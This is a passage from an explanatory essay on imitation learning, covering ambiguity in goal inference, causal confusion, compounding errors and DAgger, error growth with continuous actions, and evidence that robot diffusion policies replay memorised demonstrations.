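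Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate π, so none can be much shorter than π itself. Three absurd explanations are hardly any longer:

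- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs π regardless.
- The person wants to perform exactly the actions in π, each for its own sake, and does so.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does what they want least.

Preferring the simpler explanation also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Someone who wants to leave and plans well behaves exactly like someone who wants to stay and always picks the worst move for staying. Adding two minus signs to the program for one explanation turns it into the program for the other, so the two are almost equally simple.

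The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result requires a reasonable language, and nobody has fully defined one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that it has to describe human biases in detail. For example, in one experiment irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument about opposite goals doesn't depend on this conjecture.

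*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) accepts the impossibility result and adds assumptions to get around it. One is that a person uses the same planner across similar tasks. If someone took the shortest route on twenty other floors, a detour past the plant is better evidence that they are interested in it. Another assumption is that people pursue their goals in a roughly reasonable way, which rules out someone who wants to stay but walks out. *Human irrationality* (2021) adds that people's errors can help an observer who knows what form they take, because those errors also depend on what people want. But an observer who wrongly assumes that people are rational may end up with a worse estimate of what they want than one who ignores their behaviour.

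These assumptions are modest, and people evidently make similar ones, since they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the assumptions can't come from the recordings alone.

Behaviour cloning avoids the problem if copying the errors along with the skill is acceptable, but anyone who wants to remove the errors faces it again. Michie's steadier clone of the pole-and-cart player lacked the player's wobbles, which looked like slips, and lost most of the score as a result.

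### The brake light

Even if an observer knows the expert's goal, the recording may not show which features of the situation the expert responded to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the view through the windscreen and of the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same view with the dashboard covered.

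The first network can predict the driver's braking very well from the light. But on the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so a network that brakes only when the light is on won't brake for a pedestrian. The second network has less information but drives better. The recording is consistent with both a driver who brakes for pedestrians and one who brakes when the light is on. Testing the first network on recordings not used in training doesn't reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking occur together in those recordings too.

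An expert's previous action is often just as misleading. Suppose a driver brakes three times in a minute of driving recorded at ten frames a second. The driver's action changes only six times in 600 frames. A policy that repeats the previous action is right about 99% of the time, but it can never start to brake.

De Haan and colleagues measured the effect in five simulated tasks: getting a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. They trained two networks of the same design on the same computer-generated demonstrations. One network also received the previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the game screen. The comparison network received random noise instead of the number, or the ordinary screen without the symbol. Both predicted unseen expert actions almost perfectly. With more demonstrations, the comparison network approached the expert's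 score. The network that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed altogether. In Pong, it predicted the expert's moves better than the comparison network but played worse.

The researchers added the misleading information on purpose in these tests, but they also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which it came from an ordinary design choice. The experiment used a realistic video game to compare two networks that were identical except that one also received the car's recent path. That network predicted unseen driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99, but it drove worse. It covered 145 units of distance against 269 and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, but the network also did worse on the third driving measure, how often someone had to intervene.

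Some researchers attribute the failures to feedback, in which the policy's own actions lead it into situations unlike the recorded ones, rather than to causal confusion. The two explanations overlap, because a false cue does no harm until the situations change. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions this disagreement and lists further failures described under either name. Driving policies that receive the car's speed have learned that a stopped car stays stopped. Some general-purpose robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the written instruction. Engineers have so far needed a separate fix for each case or costly help from an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

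### What the expert knew and the recording lacks

The pedestrian was in the picture, but sometimes the real cause isn't recorded, like the operator's memory of filling the cup. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes drones that film motorway traffic from above. The films show the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind can see.

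In their simplified version, a recorded signal Z and the tail light L are each either 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The driver sees both and always acts correctly, accelerating when they match and holding back when they differ. The recording lacks L, so the driver appears to accelerate half the time whether Z is 0 or 1.

The lowest-loss clone based on Z therefore accelerates with probability 0.5 whatever Z is, and more data would not change this. The clone chooses correctly only half the time, while the driver always does, yet a driver who tossed a coin would have left the same recording.

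### When a learner treats its own actions as the expert's

A learner that remembers the whole episode may be able to work out the missing fact while an expert is acting, because the expert's choices are clues to what the expert knows. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* how this can go wrong when the learner makes the choices.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box. A model learns from many recordings of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the recordings don't include what the expert knew beforehand. It learns two correct facts about the expert:

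P(expert opens box 1) = 1/2

P(prize appears | expert opens box 1) = 1

When the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the prize is there. The expert opens box 1 with probability 1 if it holds the prize and 0 if it doesn't:

(1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

Now the model has to choose a box. It follows its prediction of the expert, which amounts to tossing a coin, and gets box 1. If it then applies the same formula to its own choice as it would to the expert's, it assigns a probability of 1 to finding a prize, although the real probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

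The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention, written do(open box 1). A coin picks box 1 half the time wherever the prize is, so the choice contains no information about the prize:

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

With repeated choices, the error can outweigh evidence from the world. Ortega and colleagues use five slot machines, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows the best machine and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates the expert starts with a probability of 0.2 that machine 3 is the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as the expert's, the new probability is

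(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

Losing has made machine 3 look better. If the model treats the choice as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out:

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08

The researchers printed three runs of twenty plays for each method. Two of the three runs that counted the model's choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine, one of them playing machine 3 nineteen times. All three runs that treated the choices as interventions moved towards the best machine. Six runs only illustrate the pattern, but the calculation shows why it occurs.

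A language model can make the same error because it predicts each token from text that includes its own earlier output. In the opening example of *Shaking the foundations*, an imaginary fast-food assistant invents a menu item and then treats its own sentence as evidence of what is on the menu. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the user's words already reveal the missing fact. It disappears if the expert's choices depended only on information the model also has. However, if developers add a model's output to its next training set, training will tend to reinforce the model's mistakes.

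### When imitation still succeeds

Imitation can still work when some information is missing. Zhang and colleagues state exactly when it can, using a causal diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The simplest sufficient condition is that the learner sees everything that directly influenced the expert's choice, and that no hidden factor affects both that choice and anything else in the diagram. Plain behaviour cloning then matches the expert's results, given enough data.

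A learner can sometimes succeed without using everything that influenced the expert. Suppose the tail light influenced the driver but made no other difference to how well the drive went. A learner that ignored the light but accelerated as often as the driver did for each value of Z would do as well as the driver on average. In general, the learner needs a set of recorded variables that, once their values are fixed, leave the action's own effect as the only connection between the action and the outcome. Zhang and colleagues call this condition the π-backdoor criterion. If such a set exists, the learner should predict the action from those variables and ignore the rest.

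If no such set exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee success, but the frequencies in the recordings sometimes can. Zhang and colleagues give a procedure for finding those cases.

One test of the criterion used a partly simulated motorway task. The recordings included the braking of a car to the left but not the weather, which affected both that braking and the outcome. A learner that used only the speed of the car in front almost reproduced the driver's distribution of outcomes, at a distance of 0.0018. As with the dashboard, adding information made the learner worse. When it also used the left-hand car's braking, the distance was 0.29.

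Success here means getting the same results as the expert in the same environment. The learner that ignores a harmless tail light doesn't have the driver's process, since the driver was responding to the light. An engineer can therefore use the conditions to determine when imitation can match the expert's results in that environment, but not when the learner acquires the expert's capacity.

### Adding to the recording

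When recordings don't show what causes an expert's action, an experimenter can find out by changing the situation. If someone switches on the brake light by hand and the driver doesn't brake, the light is not the cause. de Haan and colleagues built a similar test into training. They trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contained a policy for every subset, then ran different policies in the task and compared their total scores. On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, a few dozen runs were enough to recover most of the lost performance. In Pong, the chosen policy used the ball and paddles and ignored the printed digit. However, the method works best if the inputs already separate the relevant features, and it needs scores as well as recordings.

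The researchers could also ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagreed. This worked with relatively few questions on the two simpler tasks but not on the Atari games. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary only the state in which a task starts, so they don't need to question the expert. Their method then hides the inputs that don't influence the expert. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs no contact with the environment during training, because it assumes from the start that the previous action is the false cue. This assumption makes the method simpler but limits it to one kind of confusion. *GABRIL* (2025) uses a record of where the human was looking as a guide to what mattered. This record adds direct evidence about the expert's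 process that a list of actions lacks.

Asking the expert questions can also prevent the false beliefs in the box example. In the training scheme Ortega and colleagues propose, the learner acts, and the expert, who knows where the prize is, says what the right action would have been. The learner's own choices then vary independently of the prize, so it learns to draw no conclusions about the prize from them. Researchers also question experts to stop small errors from building up, but that is a separate problem, because the false beliefs would remain even if the learner predicted the expert perfectly.

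Recordings alone can't replace these answers. If the learner opens a different box than the expert did, the rest of that recording no longer applies. A recording of someone opening that box may come from a case where the prize was somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem and suggested that a solution would need assumptions about the hidden factor.

More recent methods make such assumptions explicit. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) deals with both facts that only the expert sees and disturbances hidden from expert and learner alike. Its method uses the earlier part of a trajectory as a statistical instrument, meaning a variable that is related to the present situation but not to the disturbance that distorts the data. The method did better than earlier causal methods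 in simulated control tasks.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the backdoor criterion to longer tasks. A simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze in a hidden wind. It can't observe its own orientation, but it has a compass that the wind disturbs. When the wind matched the demonstrations, learners that used the compass did about as well as those that ignored it, and sometimes better. When the wind changed, all four methods that used the compass fell to 0% success.

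Cloning without the compass reached the goal in 78% of runs in the medium maze, where the expert succeeded in 88%. In the large maze, it succeeded in 40% of runs and the expert in 56%. A method that ignored the compass and also practised in the maze succeeded in 59%. The benefit is less clear in the hardest task, a large maze for a humanoid robot, where the expert succeeded in only 7% of runs and plain cloning in 5%. The researchers also gave their methods the correct causal diagram. Someone who trains a robot on household recordings would have to supply that diagram, and a test under the original conditions would not show whether the diagram was wrong.

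Memory can supply a missing fact if the fact appeared earlier in the episode, but it also gives the learner access to its previous actions, which it may simply copy. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little a learner has to remember. In one task, a robot briefly sees which side to grasp an object from and which of two slots to put it in, and then has to wait. It needs two bits of memory until it grasps the object, one bit until it places it, and none afterwards. Training a learner to keep those bits is harder than calculating how many it needs. On a standard memory test with a delay of 100 steps, none of the 32 training runs that required two or three bits succeeded. The calculation also assumes that everything that influenced the expert's choice has appeared in the history, so it doesn't cover cases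 where the expert reacted to something unrecorded, such as a tail light that the camera never filmed.

In another of their tasks, the object has one of up to 512 hidden masses, and an early test movement reveals which. The mass affects how the arm moves but never which action the expert chooses. The trained policies succeeded in 91% to 99% of runs while keeping at most 0.04 bits of information about the mass during the grasp, although identifying one of 512 masses takes nine bits. Training penalised unnecessary memory, so a network trained without that penalty might keep more. Still, a policy can match the expert on this task without keeping the information about mass it would need for a later task, such as placing the heavier object at the bottom of a stack.

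## Situations the expert never got into

The sceptical argument began from the premise that a recording covers only situations the expert met. The learner's own errors can take it into other situations. Suppose a cloned driving policy steers slightly too far to the left. The camera now shows the road from a position where the expert never drove, so the policy's next action is partly a guess and more likely to be wrong. A second error takes the car further from the recorded positions, and the guesses get worse. Engineers call this compounding error. It is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use, caused here by the learner's own actions.

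### How fast errors can build up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every step a car spends off the road. The task lasts H steps, and in situations that the expert reaches, the policy disagrees with the expert at an average rate ε. A short argument gives the bound:

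1. Until its first disagreement, the policy does what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's situations.
2. The disagreement rates of the H steps add up to Hε, so the probability of at least one disagreement is at most Hε.
3. After a disagreement, the policy may fail at every remaining step, which costs at most H.

Multiplying the probability by the cost gives

extra cost ≤ Hε × H = εH²

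With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100. No policy can lose more than 100 in 100 steps, so the bound rules nothing out. A loss that large is also possible. A policy that always makes an error on the first step, but would make none in the situations the expert reaches later, has an average error rate of 1% and could lose all 100.

If a policy has a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps, its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) calculate the average loss for a policy that never recovers from its first error. With an error rate of ε and a run of H steps, the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the policy loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. In this example, the average loss is about 37 steps. A program that labelled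 100 unconnected photographs with the same error rate would mislabel one on average.

The same thing can happen when a program predicts a sequence of symbols. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last output. With a 1% error rate in training, the formula for this example gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 items.

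All of these calculations assume that the learner, after an error, cannot reliably return to situations the expert demonstrated. A policy that corrected its errors would lose far less, so the loss depends heavily on whether the recordings contain corrections to learn from.

### Why more laps did not help

Ross and colleagues tested this in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and a simple policy learned to predict the steering from the screen. The cloned policy kept falling off the track, and it fell about as often when the researchers added more laps to its training data. The laps were nearly identical, so the extra ones contained hardly any examples of a kart returning from the edge.

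The expert in the other game, Super Mario Bros., was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because no recording included a jump from that position. Its inputs included its last six actions, so causal confusion may also have contributed. Here too, more recordings of the expert made little difference.

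The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task itself, and a computer records the situations it gets into.
3. For each of those situations, the expert states what action would have been right.
4. Engineers add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
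5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in a final check.

In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that a poor first policy does not spend all its time in hopeless situations. The kart policy trained with DAgger hardly ever fell off the track after five rounds of about 1,000 images each, and never after fifteen. In Mario, the best version travelled an average of 3,030 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. It had learned to get unstuck because it got stuck in earlier rounds and the expert supplied the right action.

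The benefit was much smaller in a handwriting task, where a program read words letter by letter and used its guess for each letter to help identify the next. Training on correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The previous guess was only a small part of the program's input, and the rest was the image of the current letter, so a wrong guess could not take the program far from its training data.

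### Recoverability

DAgger can only teach a learner to recover if recovery is possible. Ross and colleagues write u for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs three steps to bring a drifting kart back, u is about 3. If a fall ended the run, u could be as large as H. A task with a small u is called recoverable, and for such tasks the bound improves to

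extra cost ≤ uHε

Here ε is the error rate in situations the learner reaches. DAgger's training data represent those situations, unlike the original recordings. With u = 3, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most 3 to the total loss, instead of up to 100.

A low ε also requires that some policy the learner can represent matches the expert in those situations. This may be impossible if a robot's body or sensors differ from a person's. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that such a learner is bound to make some mistakes, and has to try things out in the environment to discover which of them are serious. The expert's answers alone don't show which mistakes are worse.

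### When the length of the task matters

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate as given, but an engineer usually has a certain number of recordings and wants to know how much loss to expect from a policy trained on them. The difference matters because, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, behaviour cloning would learn Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example perfectly from a single recording.

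Rajaraman and colleagues therefore looked for the best that any algorithm could do with n recordings. They assume a finite list of S situations, in which knowing the right action for one reveals nothing about another, and they let the expert follow a different rule at every step. For any algorithm, there is then some task on which the expected loss is at least about

SH² / n

In the worst case, a task twice as long needs four times as many recordings for the same loss. This holds even if the expert always takes the same action in a given situation and the learner can question the expert during n runs of its own, as in DAgger. The learner doesn't know what the expert would do in a situation the learner has never visited, or where each action leads, and in the worst-case task a wrong choice there ruins the rest of the run. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate, so DAgger can't improve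 on it for every task. The kart improved because its task allowed it to recover from mistakes.

A learner that knows exactly how the world responds to its actions, perhaps from an accurate simulator, can do better because it can partly work out how to get back to recorded situations without a demonstration. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that copies the expert in recorded situations and elsewhere chooses actions that keep it close to where the expert tends to go. Its loss grows no faster than H^1.5.

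Foster, Block and Misra reached a more encouraging conclusion in their 2024 paper. They assume that the learner minimises the logarithmic loss, uses one policy for every step, and can represent the expert's policy. They also normalise the rewards so that the total for a run stays between 0 and 1, however long the run lasts. Under these conditions, the bound does not depend on the length of the task.

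The reason is easiest to see if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. A policy with the lowest logarithmic loss then fits every recording. Suppose a bad candidate would disagree with the expert somewhere in a fraction p of runs. The probability that it nevertheless fits all n recordings is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If the learner chooses among M candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits satisfies

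p ≤ ln(M/δ) / n

For a million candidates, 1,000 recordings and δ = 0.01, this gives p ≤ 0.018. The policy will follow the expert from start to finish in at least 98% of runs, and can lose at most 0.018 of the total reward on average. The task length H doesn't appear in the formula because, although a longer task offers more opportunities for error, each recording of it also contains more decisions to learn from.

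The two results agree under the same assumptions. If the expert may use a different rule at each of H steps, the learner has to choose among M^H combinations, which makes the logarithm H times larger. If each step can earn a reward of 1, the possible loss is also H times larger. Together, these two factors of H give the H² in Rajaraman and colleagues' result.

Foster and colleagues also ran experiments with Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and the Atari game BeamRider. They cloned trained networks, varying the number of recordings and the length of the runs. With the same number of recordings, the clones fell no further short of the expert when the runs were longer. That fits the theory, but walking and shooting are repetitive, so one rule works throughout. A robot cooking a meal faces new demands as it goes, so an engineer would probably need a larger set of candidate policies for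 a longer recipe.

### Actions that are never exactly right

Counting disagreements makes sense for chess moves or words, but a steering angle is a number, and a learner's number almost never matches the expert's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner with n examples can come within 1/n of the right action and still miss it every time. The first disagreement then comes at the first step, so the argument for ignoring the length of the task no longer works. The outcome depends instead on whether tiny differences fade or grow.

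In their simplest example, x is a machine's distance from its intended path, and u is the controller's correction. With a growth factor of 1.1, each step works like this:

next x = ±1.1x + u

The sign is either always plus or always minus, and the expert knows which. But the expert stays exactly on the path, so after the start the recordings show only x = 0 and u = 0, and they look the same for either sign.

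Suppose the learner's first action puts the machine off the path by 0.001. A smooth policy reacts to small deviations roughly in proportion, with u = kx, so each step multiplies the deviation by either k + 1.1 or k − 1.1. If k = −1.1, the deviation vanishes immediately when the sign is plus. When the sign is minus, the deviation is multiplied by −2.2 at every step and reaches about 2.7 after ten steps. No value of k is safe for both signs, because the two factors differ by 2.2 and can't both lie between −1 and 1. Extra recordings of the same kind would add nothing. A better inductive bias wouldn't help either, since a bias that suits one sign is wrong for the other. But a learner with memory could work out the sign by comparing its position before and after a step.

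Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems, where the effect of a disturbance dies away both under the expert's control and with no control at all. Their theorem covers policies that react smoothly to the present situation only, and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation. For some stable systems, any such policy makes errors in use that are larger than the achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows like 1.05^H over H steps, up to a ceiling, which is about 130 times for 100 steps. If the system is unstable without the expert's control, the factor can grow like 2^H, or about a million in 20 steps. This result applies to every learner, including one with memory, as long as the system has enough dimensions.

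The researchers also simulated one of the difficult stable systems. During training, the cloned policy's error on unseen expert data fell, while its error when controlling the system rose. Random commands did better than any of the learned policies, because the system settled by itself unless the controller kept reacting in the wrong way.

These are worst cases, built so that the learner can't determine which of two systems it is controlling. Many real tasks are easier. Walker2d, for example, also has continuous actions, but Foster and colleagues saw no such growth there. Still, an engineer who has only successful recordings can't tell from a low prediction error whether a task is one of the easier ones.

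### Two ways to stop the growth

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two methods that robot laboratories already use. In the first, action chunking, the policy observes the situation once and outputs a sequence of perhaps eight actions, which the robot carries out in full before the policy observes again. In a stable system, a small disturbance fades during those eight steps, whereas a policy that reacted at every step might keep amplifying it. If the chunks are long enough, the policy's error when deployed stays within a constant multiple of its error on the expert's data, however long the task lasts.

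The required chunk length is usually short, since it grows only with the logarithm of the numbers that describe the system's stability. The robot must carry out the whole chunk, because predicting eight actions and using only the first gives no protection. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate of policies trained on 100 demonstrations. The guarantee also requires the system to be stable without the policy's feedback. A robot arm is often stable in this way if the policy outputs target positions and a fast built-in controller moves the arm to them. However, the robot can't respond to anything unexpected until the chunk ends.

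The second method, noise injection, adds small random disturbances to the expert's commands to the robot during recording. The disturbances push the robot off course, and the expert steers it back. The recording pairs each situation with the expert's original command, so the learner copies the correction and not the disturbance.

Engineers also need some recordings without noise. In most systems, random pushes shift the average path slightly, so a policy trained only on disturbed runs can keep an error that more data won't remove. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that training on a mixture of noisy and noise-free recordings prevents errors from growing exponentially, even where the system is unstable without control. They assume that the system and the policies respond smoothly, and that the expert can bring the system back after a disturbance. Simchowitz and colleagues had already shown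 that plain cloning is enough if the expert's recorded situations are sufficiently spread out, and adding noise is a simple way to spread them.

Noise injection needs only one round of data collection, and the expert doesn't have to be asked about the learner's mistakes. In a simulated running task, enough noise improved the clones about as much as more complex methods that collect data over several rounds. With a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, whose early policies sometimes performed so badly that the situations they reached were of little use. These results don't conflict with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, because the worst-case tasks behind that bound offer no way to recover from a mistake.

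### Skill that success conceals

An expert driver can correct a skid, but the better the driver is, the fewer skids there are to record. Smooth demonstrations therefore teach an AI system little about how to recover from one. A clumsier expert who skids and corrects more often may leave more useful recordings.

The sceptical argument's first premise describes how people usually collect recordings, but they can collect them differently. DAgger, noise injection and the shifted camera images that Pomerleau used for his van all add situations that the expert would not normally meet. These additions come from the expert's answers, random disturbances or an engineer's geometric calculations, not from the original demonstrations. A learner that recovers well after such training may have learned to do so from the additions, so its success is weak evidence that ordinary demonstrations pass on the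 skill.

DAgger demands a lot of the expert, who has to label every situation the learner reaches, including many that no competent driver would get into. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning from Interventions* that the labels also get worse, because people who steer without feeling the effect react late and overcorrect. Switching control back and forth from moment to moment can also make the vehicle unstable.

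Spencer and colleagues instead let a person supervise the learner, much as a driver watches over cruise control. The learner drives until the supervisor sees that it is about to skid off the track. The supervisor takes over, brings the car back and returns control. An earlier method, HG-DAgger, trained the policy only on the stretches that the human drove. Spencer and colleagues use the rest of the run as well:

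- While the supervisor leaves the car alone, the method treats the learner's actions as good enough.
- When the supervisor takes over, it treats the situation that prompted this as bad.
- While the supervisor drives, it treats the actions as examples of how to get back.

The learner uses these signals to estimate how good each action is in each situation. It can learn to stay near the middle of the track and to return from the edge. In tests with a simulated car and a real one, it learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute in total.

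That minute contained far more recovery than a minute of ordinary driving would, because the expert stepped in when the learner made mistakes. The method needs an attentive supervisor, since a lapse in attention looks the same as approval. The learner is also trained only to drive well enough that nobody feels the need to correct it, which may be less skilfully than the supervisor drives. The corrections cover only the mistakes this learner made on this track, so if the car skidded for a new reason, such as ice, someone might need to take the wheel again.

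## Stored examples or a general rule: the evidence from robots

A robot that picks up cups from one table faces few enough situations that a trained policy could do well by mostly replaying its recordings, whereas Block's conversation machine would need an impossibly large memory. The most direct evidence that some policies mostly replay their recordings comes from diffusion policies, which learn dexterous tasks from as few as 50 to 200 demonstrations.

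### How a diffusion policy produces actions

A diffusion policy outputs a short sequence of actions at once, such as the next sixteen positions of the gripper. To train it, engineers take a recorded sequence and add random noise to it. A neural network receives the noisy sequence, along with the camera images from that moment, and learns to predict the noise. In use, the process runs in reverse:

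1. The program starts with a sequence of random numbers.
2. The network takes in the current camera images and the sequence, and estimates the noise in it.
3. The program subtracts part of that estimate.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, sometimes a hundred times, until a usable movement remains.
5. The robot carries out some or all of the movement, takes new images and starts again.

Different random numbers can lead a diffusion policy to pass an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in another. A policy that averaged the two paths would hit the obstacle. Many engineers credited the method's success to this flexibility. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that explanation. In its experiments, a simpler policy that predicts actions in two steps essentially matched the performance of flow policies, which are close relatives of diffusion policies.

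*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that diffusion policies succeed by memorising their demonstrations. The networks typically have over 100 million weights, far more than a few dozen demonstrations require. Engineers also keep training the networks after the error on unseen recordings starts to rise, which is normally a sign of memorising. When the researchers stopped training at the point where that error was lowest, the policy couldn't even reproduce the actions in its training data accurately.

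### Thirty cups

He and colleagues demonstrated one grasp for each of 30 cup positions, spread evenly over a table except for an empty square in the middle. A fixed camera filmed the table and another moved with the robot's wrist. After training a diffusion policy on these recordings, they tested it by placing the cup between the recorded positions, moving it slowly across the empty square, and moving it out of the fixed camera's view. If the policy had learned how the grasp depends on the cup's position, it should respond to a cup halfway between two recorded positions with a movement roughly halfway between the two recorded ones.

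To measure this, the researchers compared each new movement with the closest recorded movement and the second closest:

S = 1 − d(new, closest) / d(closest, second closest)

Here d is the average distance between matching points on two movements. If two recorded movements are 10 centimetres apart, a new movement halfway between them is 5 centimetres from each and has a similarity score S of 0.5. A movement that averages half a centimetre from the closest recording scores 0.95, and an exact repetition scores 1. The score doesn't measure whether the robot picked up the cup, so a movement that fails to do so can still score 1 if it exactly repeats a recording.

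The scores were close to 1 when the cup was in a recorded position, as they would be for any accurate policy. But even when the cup was between recorded positions, the policy closely followed one of the four nearest recorded movements instead of producing an intermediate one. When the researchers replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy still produced a recorded grasp. It tended to reproduce the same one or two recordings when given unfamiliar images.

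### A lookup table in place of the network

If the policy works like a lookup table, an actual lookup table should do about as well. He and colleagues built one, the Action Lookup Table. A small network converts each recorded moment (two images and the arm's position) into a short list of numbers called a code. They trained the network to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same moment and different codes to different moments. To control the robot, the program computes the code for the current scene, finds the most similar stored code and runs the actions recorded with it. If even the best match is poor, the program reports that the scene is unfamiliar.

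The table matched the diffusion policy's 100% success rate on the real robot. It took about 0.009 seconds to choose an action and used 45.5 megabytes of memory, while the diffusion policy took 2.65 seconds and used 5.3 gigabytes. In seven tests with distractions or altered images, the diffusion policy chose the wrong recording twice. One version of the table chose the right recording five times and flagged the other two scenes as unfamiliar.

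However, the 100% success rates are for cups in the 30 recorded positions, where replay is enough, so they show only that a table can do that task. The similarity scores are better evidence of how the diffusion policy itself works.

The table also depends on which scenes its encoder gives similar codes. Another program, which compared images pixel by pixel, found the right recording for every familiar cup position but completed only 63% of the grasps. An encoder that gives similar codes to scenes with the cup in the same place, whatever the lighting, has learned something general about the task, even if every action is retrieved from storage.

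### Twenty points or 100,000

Whether a network memorises or generalises can depend on how much data it has. He and colleagues show this with a toy example, in which a diffusion model has to produce points on the outline of a star. They trained a small network with about 146 weights and a large one with about 9.5 million, each on either 20 points or 100,000:

| | 20 points | 100,000 points |
|---|---|---|
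| Small network | Scattered points | Roughly a hexagon |
| Large network | The same 20 points | The star |

A large network trained on 20 points memorised them and produced almost nothing else. When trained on 100,000 points, the same network learned the outline the points lay on, including parts between them. The researchers think robot policies trained on a few dozen demonstrations are like the network trained on 20 points.

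The division isn't absolute. In the ellipse experiment, the large network filled in the curve where its few training points were close together but failed across wider gaps. Similarly, a robot policy could interpolate between recorded cup positions that are close together but replay a recording where they are far apart.

Whether a policy trained on a small set of demonstrations replays them also depends partly on the network's design and earlier training. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, the conference version of the study, compares three policies trained on the same recordings. The diffusion policy replayed them. ACT, a network that predicts a chunk of actions directly, produced movements in between the recorded ones but did poorly in unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a vision-language-action model with extensive earlier training, also produced in-between movements, and it coped with unfamiliar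 scenes.

### Why replay can work

A memorised movement sounds too rigid for a world in which cups move. But a policy can store short pieces of movement and look at the scene again after each one. Suppose a gripper with a wrist camera has a table with only three entries:

- Cup to the left: move one centimetre left.
- Cup to the right: move one centimetre right.
- Cup in the centre: close the gripper.

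If the cup is seven centimetres to the right, the robot looks up "move right" seven times and then closes the gripper. It can reach a cup at any distance, even one from which no recording started. The complete trajectory is then new, although every action in it was stored. He et al. similarly argue that a policy can be reactive even if its actions are memorised.

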